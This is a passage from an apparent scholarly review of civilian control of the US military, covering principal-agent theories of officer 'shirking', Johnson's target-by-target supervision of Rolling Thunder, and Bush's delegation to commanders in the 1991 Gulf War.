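| Weighted average | −0.023 | −0.024 | −0.034 |

All nine results are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The coefficients come from an ordinal probit, a method for outcomes that have an order but no natural unit, so their size is easier to see in an example. If an operation has an even chance of exceeding some level of risk, a coefficient of −0.030 means that a 10-point rise in disapproval lowers that chance from 50 to about 38 percent. Across the nine estimates, the chance falls to between 25 and 41 percent. That would be a large effect, since disapproval in the sample ranged from about 9 to 69 percent.

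Two of the control variables bear on the motive. Operations with allies tended to use lower-tech force. Chávez and Gannon had expected this, because a president who can share the blame has less need to avoid risk. But higher American casualties also went with lower-tech force in all nine models, which doesn't fit easily with a theory that presidents fear casualties. Chávez and Gannon suggest that the army was replacing its losses in places where it already had many troops.

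The study measures civilian control only indirectly, without counting how many targets a president approved or how many plans a defense secretary rewrote. If a president chose bombing to keep troops out of danger but left the bombing plan to the general, the operation would score the same as one in which she chose every target. Chávez and Gannon acknowledge that the generals may also have wanted the high-tech option. The data leave out CIA drone strikes, over which presidents have had some of their most direct control.

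The spread of drones may also account for some of the association. Presidents usually become less popular during their time in office, and drones became more common over the same years. The models control for the stage of the campaign but not for the calendar year.

The underlying data come from Wikipedia, which probably covers secret operations badly. In a journal article, *A Wiki-Based Dataset of Military Operations with Novel Strategic Technologies (MONSTr)*, Gannon and Chávez (2023) describe how they extracted the data. The analysis of disapproval was a draft for a 2023 conference, and Gannon's website still listed it as a working paper in December 2025. The analysis is suggestive evidence that political weakness changes how presidents use force, and weaker evidence that it makes them supervise more closely.

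### Why shirking and preferences are hard to measure

Scholars have to identify shirking before they can explain it, and Wood gives several reasons why it is hard to identify. Wars are too rare to be a regular test of how well military leaders do their work. Civilians can't tell from a war plan how much thought went into it, the way anyone can see whether a mechanic has changed a tire. The services also do such different jobs that civilians learn little by comparing one with another. The Joint Chiefs have also refused to give the secretary of defense records of their internal deliberations.

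Orders can also fail without any resistance at the top. Wood borrows an example from the economist Gordon Tullock, in which an organization has ten levels and each obeys 90 percent of the orders it receives. People at the bottom then carry out only about 35 percent of the leader's wishes (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). A president seeing this might wrongly blame her generals.

Hidden shirking could distort Feaver's comparison of the Cold War with the 1990s. Much of the shirking of the 1990s took the form of leaks and public quarrels, which are easy to see. The Air Force's bombing plans were a less visible kind, from the period when Feaver codes the military as working. If civilians and historians missed many such cases, the Cold War military was less obedient than it looks. Public quarrels are also hard to interpret. *How to Kill a Military Career* points out that military influence,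 tension, compliance and monitoring are hard to separate, since officers may quarrel with civilians about the monitoring itself.

Jeff Donnithorne objects that Feaver treats the military as a single agent. In his book *Four Guardians* (2018), he argues that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps have different cultures, which shape what each thinks a war is for and how to fight it. When a policy is ambiguous, each service interprets it through its own culture, according to *Principled Agents*, an article on the same framework. A single value for the preference gap would hide differences like those over Vietnam. By Wood's account, the Army wanted a large ground force in the South, the Air Force wanted to bomb the North, and the Navy saw the war as a distraction from its other priorities. When the Joint Chiefs recommended 90,000 more troops, the Marine commandant offered Johnson a plan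 for only 5,000 more Marines, and Johnson took it.

Donnithorne also separates the stage when officers advise from the stage when they carry out a decision. During the advisory stage, he argues, civilians and officers bargain over both the policy and "implementation slack," meaning how closely civilians will monitor the policy and how much freedom officers will have. A president might therefore monitor generals lightly even though she distrusts them, because she gave them more freedom in exchange for their support, so light monitoring is not reliable evidence of trust.

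Jim Golby, a former adviser to the vice president and to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, finds this idea valuable but untested. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, he notes that both of Donnithorne's case studies concern new joint organizations and are more than three decades old. Neither covers the years after the Goldwater-Nichols Act, which reduced the power of the individual services. Golby also thinks Donnithorne goes too far in assuming that American officers only ask how to comply with a policy, since some try to avoid missions they think unwise.

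Most of this theory assumes that officers want as much autonomy as they can get. *More Isn't Always Better* (Harnly 2024), a longer study of Air Force disputes with divided civilian leaders, found an instance where the service preferred less autonomy in carrying out a policy. Its three cases were the A-10, the Space Force and the repeal of the ban on women flying in combat, so they show little about how officers behave in a war. But even one exception is a problem for Feaver's model, which treats the promise of autonomy as a reward and its loss as a punishment.

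Officers may want detailed instructions partly because responsibility moves to whoever gave them. After the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress he had warned that leaving quickly could cause the Afghan government to collapse. He and his colleagues testified that the president had heard their advice, made his decision, and had it carried out. An officer who expects a mission to fail might therefore welcome a president who insists on approving every step. Close monitoring would then be partly the officer's choice, and threatening to continue it would not deter the officer.

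## Approving bombing targets one by one: North Vietnam, 1965 to 1968

Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam, lasted from March 2, 1965 to October 31, 1968. President Johnson wanted to slow the flow of men and supplies from North Vietnam to the communist insurgency in South Vietnam, raise morale in the South and persuade Hanoi that continuing would bring it heavy losses. Thompson (2000) writes in *To Hanoi and Back*, an official Air Force history, that no earlier president had involved himself so closely in choosing targets and tactics. The bombing failed to achieve its aims, and many officers blamed the supervision. If intrusive monitoring does serious harm to operations, the harm should be easy to find in this campaign.

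### From the field to the White House and back

The Joint Chiefs wanted Johnson to approve a whole campaign at the start. *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War*, by the military lawyer W. Hays Parks, describes their plan, which listed 94 fixed targets such as bridges, ports and supply dumps, and gave two to six weeks to each phase. The Pentagon's general counsel found the list lawful. Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, rejected both the list and the phases, and instead approved targets a week at a time, and later a month at a time.

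Target proposals usually followed the same route. Air Force and Navy commanders in the region reported to Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, the head of Pacific Command, who sent his requests to the Joint Chiefs. The chiefs put them to McNamara in formal memoranda. A civilian office in the Pentagon, International Security Affairs, managed the campaign for McNamara, and the State Department judged how China, the Soviet Union and other governments would react. Johnson decided, often over lunch, and the Joint Chiefs sent Sharp the order.

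North Vietnam's oil tanks went through every stage of this process. *The Air War in North Vietnam*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers (the Defense Department's secret history of the war, which the *New York Times* obtained in 1971), reports that the chiefs proposed attacking the tanks in September 1965, along with power plants and other targets. McNamara rejected this within two weeks as a dangerous escalation. The chiefs tried again in November. By March 1966 they were calling it the "highest priority action not yet approved," and McNamara now supported hitting seven of the nine tank sites. Johnson put off the decision at his lunch on March 28 because South Vietnam was in political turmoil.

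Johnson decided in favor of the strikes around the end of May. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, urged him to reconsider, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked him to wait in case a Canadian envoy brought back a peace offer from Hanoi. The envoy returned without one. On June 22 the chiefs ordered Sharp to strike at first light on June 24. Bad weather delayed the attack by a day, then Washington canceled it because of a press leak, and a new order set it for June 29. Between 1:10 and 2:27 that morning Johnson had 11 telephone conversations, according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

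The attack came almost ten months after the first proposal, and weather and the leak caused only five days of that delay. The rest came from disagreement about whether to strike at all, so faster paperwork would have saved very little time.

### Who sat at the Tuesday lunch

In May 1967 the regular members were Johnson, Rusk, McNamara, the national security adviser Walt Rostow and the press secretary George Christian. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, came sometimes. They met for about two hours, sometimes twice a week, usually with about a dozen items on the agenda, according to a journalist's notes from talks with the State Department officials Benjamin Read and William Bundy (National Security Archive, 1967). Nobody took notes at the meetings. Read pieced the decisions together from what Rusk and Rostow told him afterwards, and could not tell how much he had missed. According to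 the journalist's notes, the group was also too small, and its members too tired and comfortable with one another, to produce enough different views.

Accounts differ on when General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in July 1964, began attending the lunches. According to his official Joint Chiefs of Staff biography, he attended regularly for the next four years. *Rolling Thunder* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005) quotes Sharp's complaint that no professional military man was present until late 1967.

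The archives mostly support Sharp. The list of members from May 1967 omits Wheeler, as does the list for a lunch in 1965. According to a *Memorandum for the Record* from the Office of the Historian, McNamara reported at the 1965 lunch that the chiefs wanted to bomb missile sites and airfields, but he told Johnson it was too early to consider it. The LBJ Library's *Tom Johnson's Notes of Meetings* (2024) covers White House meetings regularly from July 1967. Its folder list names four guests at the lunch of July 25, none of them an officer. Wheeler is first listed at a lunch on October 17, and he appears often in 1968. He was in hospital in late September, which may explain some of his absences that autumn but not the one in July.

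For the first two and a half years, McNamara usually conveyed the chiefs' case at the lunch, though Wheeler saw Johnson at other meetings throughout the campaign. Early in 1966, for example, Johnson asked Wheeler how many aircraft he could send without bringing up another carrier. Wheeler said 300, and Johnson told him to send them, according to notes from the Office of the Historian.

### One lunch: September 26, 1967

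The Office of the Historian published a White House aide's notes of this lunch as *Notes of Meeting*. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach sat in for Rusk, who was in New York. The other guests were McNamara, Helms, Rostow and Christian.

McNamara relayed the chiefs' requests to lift the restrictions around Hanoi, to attack Phuc Yen (the main base for North Vietnam's MiG fighters), and to hit targets within ten miles of Hanoi again without asking each time. He argued against most of this. Henry Kissinger, then a private go-between, was trying to open talks through a North Vietnamese official in Paris, and McNamara thought heavier bombing would damage that effort. In any case, commanders had not yet struck 25 targets that Johnson had authorized. But McNamara saw no great risk of a Soviet reaction to an attack on Phuc Yen, and said he would not strongly oppose one.

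Johnson asked, "What are the arguments of the Joint Chiefs of Staff?" McNamara answered that North Vietnam was rebuilding a power plant and had two Hanoi bridges back in use, and that the chiefs thought it important to hit industrial targets. He added that he found none of these arguments strong. Wheeler was absent, so McNamara alone presented the chiefs' case, though he disagreed with it.

Katzenbach wanted to keep the Paris channel open, even if that meant leaving the Hanoi area alone. Helms doubted that sparing the area would affect the talks. Rostow agreed that the bombing there and the talks were unconnected, but suggested waiting another week. Johnson was more eager to bomb than McNamara or Katzenbach. He thought the North Vietnamese were playing the Americans for suckers, and he wanted "all the targets hit that we dare approve" before any pause.

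McNamara finally suggested authorizing Phuc Yen that day and watching for replies from Paris. Johnson said he was ready to do that, then decided to wait a week. Pacific Command received permission later the same day and lost it within three days. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the State Department had promised a visiting European dignitary that he could land safely at Phuc Yen. Johnson approved the target again on October 18, the day after Wheeler's first recorded lunch, and aircraft struck on October 24 and 25, according to a Pacific Command report quoted in Rolling Thunder Remembered's *24 October 1967 Phuc Yen MiG Airbase JCS 6 Finally*. The timing alone does not show that Wheeler influenced the decision, since Johnson had already approved the same target once without him.

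### What Washington decided for the commanders

Washington set the details of strikes as well as the targets. Lieutenant General Joseph Moore, who commanded the Air Force units early in the campaign, said that he could not then send a single aircraft north until Washington had told him how many bombs it would carry, how many aircraft would fly with it and when it would be over the target. If bad weather made them miss that time, he had to "cancel it and start over again." The monsoon hampered flying for about six months of each year, so the rule must have wasted a good deal of effort, though Moore gave no count of the cancelled strikes.

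Other limits applied to whole areas. Hanoi had a restricted zone with a radius of 30 miles, where every fixed target needed White House approval, and inside it a prohibited zone with a radius of 10 miles, where approval was rarer. Haiphong, the main port, had zones of 10 and 4 miles. A buffer 25 to 30 miles deep ran along the Chinese border. At first, crews could attack a missile site only if it fired at them. Navy pilots once found 111 missiles on railcars near Hanoi and could not get permission to bomb them.

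The North Vietnamese exploited these rules. General William Momyer, Moore's successor, said that they put missile sites inside the protected ten miles around Hanoi, where the missiles could hit aircraft up to 27 miles from the city. Most of the supply targets worth attacking lay within 30 miles. Parks thinks that approving targets in weekly batches also helped North Vietnam place its missiles in ambush, because it could guess the routes of the next flights.

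Some restrictions became stricter as they passed down the chain of command. The White House told commanders to avoid targets in populated areas. Parks reports that subordinate commanders, fearing the consequences of an incident, quickly turned this into a ban. This is an operational drawback of close monitoring, but it is easy to miss because the ban does not appear in any order from Washington.

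### How control loosened

Johnson gave up a good deal of this control over time, though he sometimes took it back.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| March 1965 | Bombing stays south of the 19th parallel, far from Hanoi |
| October–November 1965 | Johnson approves the first targets around Hanoi and Haiphong |
| Spring 1966 | Crews may hunt along some roads and railways in the northeast, the region of the two cities |
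| June 1966 | Aircraft strike the oil tanks at Hanoi and Haiphong |
| December 1966 | After strikes that damage civilian areas, Johnson requires his own approval for any attack within ten nautical miles of Hanoi |
| February–April 1967 | Johnson approves the mining of rivers and attacks on a steel works, power plants and two MiG bases |
| October 1967 | Aircraft strike Phuc Yen |
| March 31, 1968 | Johnson stops the bombing north of the 19th parallel |

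The number of sorties (single flights by one aircraft) also rose, from about 2,000 a month in mid-1965 to about 12,000 a month by October 1966. Fighters flew 304,000 sorties over the whole campaign.

By October 1967 Johnson had authorized 94 percent of the fixed targets that the chiefs considered important. McNamara told him that 24 of the 412 remained unauthorized, in a conversation that a veteran's blog, Rolling Thunder Remembered, reconstructs in *7 October 1967 LBJ Hit All You Can*.

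The White House did not choose the targets for most flights. In 1966, Parks writes, aircraft flew 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam, and only about 1,000 went against the 22 fixed targets that Johnson had authorized. The other 99 percent were armed reconnaissance, in which crews flew along roads, railways and rivers and attacked the trucks, trains or boats they found. Washington set the areas and the total number of flights, and commanders and crews decided the rest. Johnson's boast that the Air Force could not bomb the smallest outhouse without checking with him was close to the truth only for fixed targets.

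Parks uses the same figures to criticize waste. Two-thirds of the strikes fell in the southernmost part of North Vietnam, where supplies had already been spread among many vehicles, and expensive jets chased single trucks. Commanders had wide discretion over targets that Johnson could easily delegate, but very little over those they thought mattered. A count of sorties therefore understates how much control Johnson kept.

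### Why the civilians watched so closely

Johnson's main fear was a war with China or the Soviet Union, both of which were arming North Vietnam. China had entered the Korean War in 1950 when American troops approached its border. At a meeting in May 1965 (*Notes of a Meeting*, Office of the Historian), Rusk warned of a "flash point" near Hanoi beyond which bombing would bring the Russians in. The group spent part of that evening discussing a single barracks, target 294, because it lay ten miles farther north than any earlier strike. Johnson also asked about the new missile sites. McNamara replied that they could not attack them without first attacking the MiG airfields, and that they had not reached that point.

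The second reason was bargaining. Johnson's advisers wanted to increase the bombing in steps, so that each step would carry the threat of another and Hanoi would always have something left to lose. McNamara thought bombing the barracks could send a message to Hanoi and Beijing. For this purpose, the number of aircraft was a matter of policy. When Johnson was planning to resume bombing early in 1966, his aide Bill Moyers worried that four times as many flights would look like escalation. This partly explains the orders that annoyed Moore.

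Approving targets one by one also led to mistakes. In 1965 John McNaughton, who headed International Security Affairs, thought that leaving the missile sites alone would signal to North Vietnam not to use them. On July 24 a Soviet crew at one of the sites shot down an American fighter.

Civilian leaders also distrusted the chiefs. Parks says that Johnson was uneasy with the military and relied on its advice less than any president since Woodrow Wilson, and that McNamara made adversaries of his senior officers. Parks is unsympathetic to both men, but the meeting notes also show that the civilians and the chiefs wanted very different things. The chiefs wanted sudden, heavy attacks, which the civilians feared might widen the war. In September 1967 McNamara expected the military to still be asking for more targets whenever a bombing pause began.

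The way control loosened suggests that fear of a wider war mattered more than distrust of particular officers. The list of forbidden targets shrank even though Wheeler and Sharp kept their jobs and their advice changed little. McNamara, however, came to see less danger. In May 1965 he was unwilling to bomb the airfields, but by September 1967 he saw no great risk in attacking the largest of them. Bundy and Read noticed in 1967 that each step that met no serious response weakened the position of the people who had warned against it. Politics could instead explain the last approvals, since by then senators were attacking Johnson for holding the Air Force back.

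If the system was meant to coordinate bombing with diplomacy, it did so badly. In December 1966 American aircraft hit Hanoi while Polish diplomats were arranging contacts with North Vietnam. Bundy told the journalist that he and Rusk were boarding a plane when they heard about the first of these strikes. In August 1967 aircraft hit Hanoi harder than ever before on the same day that Washington sent its new peace formula, as McNamara reminded the others at the September lunch. This probably happened because Johnson approved targets in advance and the strikes went ahead when the weather allowed. He therefore controlled which buildings were bombed but not always the day, which mattered more to the diplomats.

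### The claim that interference lost the air war

Senator John Stennis of Mississippi led the Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, which heard testimony from Wheeler, Momyer and McNamara in August 1967. Its report, *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967), came out at the end of that month. The report said that civilians had consistently overruled the Joint Chiefs' unanimous advice to wage a systematic and hard-hitting campaign, and that this had "shackled the true potential of airpower." The subcommittee wanted the military to have more say, particularly over tactical details.

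The hearings also let the officers bypass McNamara and put their case to another set of elected civilians, as one would expect from Deborah Avant's argument about divided principals. It is hard to call this shirking, because answering a congressional committee's questions is part of an officer's job.

Parks later wrote that the restrictions did damage because the slow build-up gave North Vietnam time. It organized more than 500,000 civilians to repair roads and move supplies, put another 250,000 people into air defense, and imported about 2,000 generators to replace the power plants it expected to lose. The oil strikes seem to fit his account well. American aircraft had destroyed 70 percent of North Vietnam's bulk storage by August 1966, but Hanoi had already moved fuel into drums and underground tanks. In September, American intelligence agencies found no sign of a shortage.

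But the same episode can also count against him. In June, before the strikes, the CIA estimated that losing the bulk tanks would not by itself stop Hanoi from supporting the war. Tankers kept arriving off Haiphong and unloaded into barges at night. An attack in September 1965 would have hit the tanks when they held more fuel, but it would not have stopped new deliveries. The chiefs knew this, so they also wanted to mine the harbor. Their case therefore depends on the whole campaign they proposed, including the mining, which Johnson rejected because he feared the Soviet reaction. In February 1967 his ambassador in Moscow warned that the reaction would be extremely adverse.

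The missile rules also did harm, but less than the anger about them suggests. North Vietnam fired almost 5,000 missiles and brought down 101 American aircraft with them. Antiaircraft guns caused about 68 percent of aircraft losses, though missiles contributed to these because pilots dodged them by flying low, within range of the guns.

Clodfelter (1987), in *Air Power and Limited War*, argues that the president's controls were only one of several reasons the bombing failed. He wrote it as a history dissertation while he was an Air Force officer, so he had no obvious motive to excuse the civilian leaders. He also cites their disagreement about what the bombing was for, the monsoon, poor management by the military, and the reluctance of both civilian and military leaders to bomb civilians. His main argument, though, is about doctrine. Between the world wars, American airmen had come to believe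 that bombing an industrial country's steel, power and transport would destroy its ability and its will to fight. The air chiefs still believed this in the 1960s, but most communist forces in the South before 1968 were guerrillas who needed very little from outside.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the routes to the South can carry 300 tons of supplies a day and the guerrillas need 30. If bombing stops 80 percent of the traffic, 60 tons still arrive, twice what they need. Bombing would have to stop more than 90 percent to affect the fighting. When the guerrillas need so little of what the routes can carry, it hardly matters whether a president or a general chose the targets.

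Parks would reply that the chiefs understood this, and that their list concentrated on ports and the railways from China because they saw North Vietnam as a channel for other countries' supplies. Nobody tried closing all of those routes at once early in the war, and the dispute is over whether doing so could have cut the flow below the small amount the guerrillas needed. Clodfelter also had no access to the North Vietnamese leaders' archives, which would be the best evidence of how the bombing affected them.

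The military also bears some of the blame. Aircraft based in Thailand came under one Air Force headquarters on the ground and another in the air, partly so that Pacific Command could keep the Army-dominated command in Saigon from controlling the northern air war. *Chairmen in Crisis* (Poole and Andrade, 2013), a study from the Joint Chiefs' own history office, examines the planning of the campaign in 1964. It starts from the premise that the chairman spoke for the chiefs, so much of the failure was his when their advice was rejected or did not work. Whether the fault lay with the men who held the post or with the institution remains an open question.

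Clodfelter's more damaging objection to the Stennis report concerns the purpose of the controls. He separates positive objectives, which a country achieves by using force, from negative ones, which it achieves only by limiting force. Johnson's positive objective was an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. His negative one was to keep China and the Soviet Union out of the war, and the controls on bombing followed directly from it. Someone who says that interference lost the war is comparing Rolling Thunder with a campaign in which Johnson accepted a greater risk of fighting China. That campaign might have been better, but it would have required a change of policy as well as of supervision. Restrictions that did not help keep China and the Soviet Union out, such as Moore's fixed times over the target, are easier to condemn.

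On a more generous reading, both sides learned from the campaign. Thompson calls the constraints self-defeating, but he came to view the Air Force's record more favorably than he had expected. American crews acquired jamming pods and specialized aircraft to hunt missile radars, and the Air Force began to look seriously for bombs that could hit a bridge in any weather. North Vietnam learned to scatter its fuel, hide missiles in the protected zones and bulldoze fords beside broken bridges. Gradual pressure gave both sides time to adapt, but North Vietnam only had to adapt well enough to hold out.

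### The comparison with 1972

Officers who blame interference often point to 1972, when North Vietnam invaded the South in the spring and President Nixon answered with two bombing campaigns, Linebacker I from May to October and Linebacker II over 11 days in December. Commanders had more freedom to choose targets. Aircraft mined the ports and B-52 heavy bombers struck close to Hanoi, both of which Johnson had refused to allow. The bombing helped halt the invasion, and a peace agreement followed in January 1973.

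Almost everything else had changed as well, as Clodfelter points out.

| | Rolling Thunder | Linebacker I and II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President's aim | A lasting non-communist South Vietnam | American withdrawal without an imminent communist takeover |
| China and the Soviet Union | Might enter the war | Nixon had improved relations with both |
| Forces in the South | Mostly guerrillas until 1968 | A conventional invading army |
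| Bombs | Mostly unguided | Laser-guided bombs in use |
| Weather | Monsoon for half of each year | Invasion came just before the best flying season |
| Choice of targets | Tight control, looser in 1967 | More latitude for commanders |

The invading army's supply needs made a great difference. It used about 1,000 tons of supplies a day, mainly fuel for tanks and trucks, according to Earl Tilford in The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans. Unlike the guerrillas in the example, it could not survive on the supplies that got past the bombers. Laser guidance also let a few aircraft destroy a bridge that had earlier taken repeated raids.

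The other changes also partly explain Nixon's looser control. Once he had an understanding with Beijing and Moscow, a bomb in the wrong place was much less likely to start a larger war, so he had less reason to check each target. He might have kept more of Johnson's controls if he had faced the same risks.

Those controls had not disappeared between the two campaigns. General John Lavelle, who commanded the Air Force in Vietnam shortly before the invasion, lost his job after an airman reported that false records were hiding a few small raids on the North. If the charge was right, the raids were what Feaver calls shirking, and the airman's report was the "fire alarm" that revealed them.

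The 1972 bombing also achieved less than the comparison implies. The agreement left about 100,000 North Vietnamese troops in the South, and the South fell in 1975. Thompson calls the difference air power made "tardy and temporary." Many air commanders still took December 1972 as proof that their doctrine had been right all along, and the memory of Johnson's lunches shaped how they wanted to fight in 1991.

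Rolling Thunder itself is a somewhat fairer test, because Johnson loosened control in 1967 while the enemy, the aims and the weapons stayed much the same. Sharp thought the air war went quite well that year, and believed that fewer restrictions in 1968 would have won it. But in January 1968, three months after Johnson had authorized almost every target the chiefs considered important, North Vietnam launched the Tet Offensive, its largest attack of the war up to then. This counts against the claim that target approval kept the bombing from succeeding. Even so, Haiphong's harbor was still open and North Vietnam had had more than two years to prepare, so we can't infer what the chiefs' plan would have done in 1965.

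## Setting the aim and leaving the plan to commanders: the 1991 Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces in January 1991, attacked on the ground on February 24, and stopped four days later with Kuwait free and few coalition soldiers dead. Many American officers remember the war as the opposite of Rolling Thunder, because President George H. W. Bush set the aim and let his generals work out how to achieve it. That is a fair description of most of the campaign, but it leaves out the several times civilians stepped in and the muddled ending, when they mostly stood back.

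### The rule officers took from Vietnam

Most of the senior commanders in 1991 had served in Vietnam as young officers. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who ran the Gulf War as head of Central Command, wrote in his memoir that they "all remembered feeling abandoned by our countrymen," as quoted in C-SPAN's interview *It Doesn't Take a Hero* (1992). Many also thought that civilians had lost the Vietnam War by limiting force and meddling in how the military used it. Ronald Reagan took up this view, promising that the country would never again ask young men to fight in "a war our government is afraid to let them win," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Weinberger Doctrine*.

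General Colin Powell, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1989, blamed officers as well. He says in Frontline's *Oral History*, a set of interviews for a television documentary on the Gulf War, that some senior officers of the Vietnam period failed to make civilians choose clearly. The rule that came out of Vietnam was therefore that officers should insist on a clear aim and enough force, and that civilians should supply both and then not interfere in the fighting. This resembles Huntington's bargain, except that officers may press civilians hard on policy before the fighting starts.

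The American intervention in Lebanon seemed to confirm that civilian leaders should set a clear aim and leave the plan to commanders. In October 1983 a suicide truck bomber in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen on a peacekeeping mission that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Weinberger's Six Tests* (2004) calls ill-defined. Powell complains that political officials had ordered battleships to fire into the conflict against military judgment, and suggests that the people being shelled retaliated.

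Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, turned these lessons into conditions for going to war. Weinberger (1984), in *The Uses of Military Power*, told the National Press Club that the United States should send troops into combat abroad only after applying six tests:

1. The vital interests of the country or its allies are at stake.
2. The government commits enough force to win, or commits none.
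3. It has clear political and military objectives and knows how its forces can achieve them.
4. It keeps reassessing whether the forces still fit the objectives.
5. It can reasonably expect the support of the public and Congress.
6. Force is the last resort.

The tests affect supervision indirectly. A president who had settled the aim and the size of the force beforehand would have less reason than Johnson had to use the details of the bombing to control risks and send messages. None of the tests covers who chooses the targets, and the fourth requires civilians to keep paying attention.

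People later confused Weinberger's list with the one Powell published in 1992 as a series of questions. Powell asked whether the objective was important and clear, whether peaceful means had failed, whether force would work and at what cost, and how the situation might develop once force had changed it. Weinberger's list has nothing like the last question, which proved the hardest in Iraq.

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 put part of the officers' rule into law. Before it, the Joint Chiefs advised the president as a committee, and each service kept a good deal of control over its own forces in the field. The act made the chairman the principal military adviser. It also gave each combatant commander authority over the forces assigned to a mission, to match the commander's responsibility for the result. During the Vietnam War, Air Force units in Thailand answered to two headquarters. In 1991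 Schwarzkopf put a single officer, Lieutenant General Chuck Horner, in charge of the air campaign. When the Army and the Marines quarreled over air support, Schwarzkopf had his own deputy settle it.

Civilians gained one commander to hold responsible, but they also heard fewer rival opinions. Johnson had been able to choose between the services' competing proposals on troops for Vietnam, while Bush would normally hear one plan from Powell.

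### What Bush left to the generals

On October 30, 1990, Powell took two plans to the White House. The first was to defend Saudi Arabia, which the forces already on their way could do. The second was to drive Iraq out of Kuwait with a wide sweep around the western end of the Iraqi line, which needed a force roughly twice as large. Bush asked whether air power alone could force Iraq out, and Powell said he could not take that chance. By Powell's account, the president heard everyone out and then approved the second plan.

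Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, gives a more dramatic account in the Miller Center's *Interview with Robert M. Gates* (2000). The generals' request came a week before the midterm elections and required Bush to call up the National Guard and the Reserves. Bush stood up, told Defense Secretary Dick Cheney "You've got it, let me know if you need more," and walked out. Cheney asked whether the president knew what he had just authorized, and the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, replied that Bush knew perfectly well. The accounts agree that the generals got the force they had asked for.

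In Frontline's *Oral History*, Secretary of State James Baker pointed to Vietnam when asked why Bush was so determined to give the military what it wanted. Bush made the same connection publicly on the night the bombing began, when he promised that the troops would not have to fight "with one hand tied behind their back."

The civilians also relied on the commanders' view of how the campaign was going. Schwarzkopf wanted air power to reduce the Iraqi army to a set strength before the ground attack. Horner's staff and the intelligence agencies in Washington disagreed about how much the bombing had destroyed. Powell eventually told Schwarzkopf that the government would accept the field commanders' estimate. Schwarzkopf says in his interview for Frontline's *Oral History* that the ground war would have started much later without this decision. But by accepting the estimate, civilians gave up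 one of their few independent checks on what the commanders told them.

Schwarzkopf complained that he had too little direction. He says he never received a strategic directive like the one for the Normandy landings in 1944, only telephone calls that seldom led to anything on paper. He worked out his own objectives, which were to get the Iraqis out of Kuwait and damage their army so badly that it could not come back. But Bush signed a written order, National Security Directive 54, on January 15. Its objectives included destroying the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, as an effective fighting force, and only the president could decide that the objectives had been met. Either the order reached Schwarzkopf in some other form or it made little impression on him.

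### Cheney and the first ground plan

The sweep to the west was the second version of the plan. On October 11 Schwarzkopf's staff had briefed the White House on the first, in which a single corps would attack straight through the Iraqi defenses toward high ground north of Kuwait City. The presentation alarmed civilian officials, and Scowcroft says it sounded like "a briefing by people who didn't want to do it."

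Scowcroft suspected what Feaver calls shirking, since a general can steer a president away from war by offering only a terrible way to fight it. Powell's views made the suspicion reasonable. Powell, who accepts the label "reluctant warrior," hoped sanctions would spare the country a war, and on September 24 he had described a long sanctions policy to Bush.

Schwarzkopf denies any gamesmanship, and he is probably telling the truth about his motives. By his account, he had objected to showing the plan at all, and his last slide stated that he did not recommend it. The Iraqis outnumbered him by at least three to one, and an attacker normally wants that advantage for himself. A flanking move would have taken more troops, because some must hold the enemy in place at the front while others go around. Schwarzkopf had also told Bush in early August that expelling Iraq would require a considerably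 larger force, long before anyone could accuse him of inventing the requirement to avoid a war.

Cheney meanwhile had some of his own people working on a rival plan. Henry Rowen, an assistant secretary of defense, describes it in *Inchon in the Desert*, published in The National Interest. Rowen had read some Arab history and concluded that armies could cross Iraq's western desert quickly. Occupying it would keep Iraq's mobile Scud missiles out of range of Israel and put American troops within 60 miles of Baghdad. Cheney told him to form a secret planning cell. Dale Vesser, a retired general, ran the cell and estimated that the operation needed 200,000 more troops.

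Cheney took the idea to Bush and pressed it on Powell and Schwarzkopf, who thought the distances made it unworkable. In his memoir, Schwarzkopf called the plan "as bad as it possibly could be." But Powell also knew that the one-corps plan was inadequate, and he ordered one that went around the Iraqis. Rowen, drawing on the journalist Michael Gordon and the retired Marine general Bernard Trainor, presents the western sweep partly as a concession to Cheney.

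It is hard to say how much credit Cheney's cell deserves, because Rowen had an interest in defending his own idea and Schwarzkopf says he could describe a flanking attack as soon as someone offered him the troops. The cell more certainly let Cheney compare one staff's work with another's, as the British staff studies had done for Roosevelt. When the generals rejected his plan, Cheney did not impose it, and they kept control of the operation.

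### Dismissing General Dugan

In September 1990 the Air Force chief of staff, General Michael Dugan, told reporters traveling with him that bombing would be the main weapon against Iraq and that Saddam Hussein himself would be a target. Newspapers printed this on September 16, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney dismissed Dugan the next day. Cheney objected to what Dugan had disclosed and to his speaking about decisions that belonged to others. The air campaign changed little, and much of what Dugan had described took place.

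Under Goldwater-Nichols a service chief commands no troops in a war, so Cheney could dismiss Dugan without disrupting Schwarzkopf's preparations. If Feaver is right that officers obey partly because they expect punishment, the dismissal was far more useful than it was disruptive, because it came at the start of the crisis and every general in the Pentagon saw it.

Cheney watched Schwarzkopf's behavior too. According to Deseret News' *Schwarzkopf Came Close to Losing Job*, the journalist Rick Atkinson reports in his book *Crusade* that Cheney disliked how Schwarzkopf conducted himself and treated subordinates, and considered firing him. Cheney instead assigned a three-star general as a buffer between Schwarzkopf and his staff, which left Schwarzkopf in command and in charge of the plan.

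### Sending aircraft after the Scuds

Iraq began firing Scuds at Israel on the second night of the war. Bush's advisers feared that Israel would strike back and that the Arab members would then leave the coalition, as Cheney explains in KET's *Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney on Coalition Building* (2020). They told Schwarzkopf to send more aircraft to hunt the mobile launchers.

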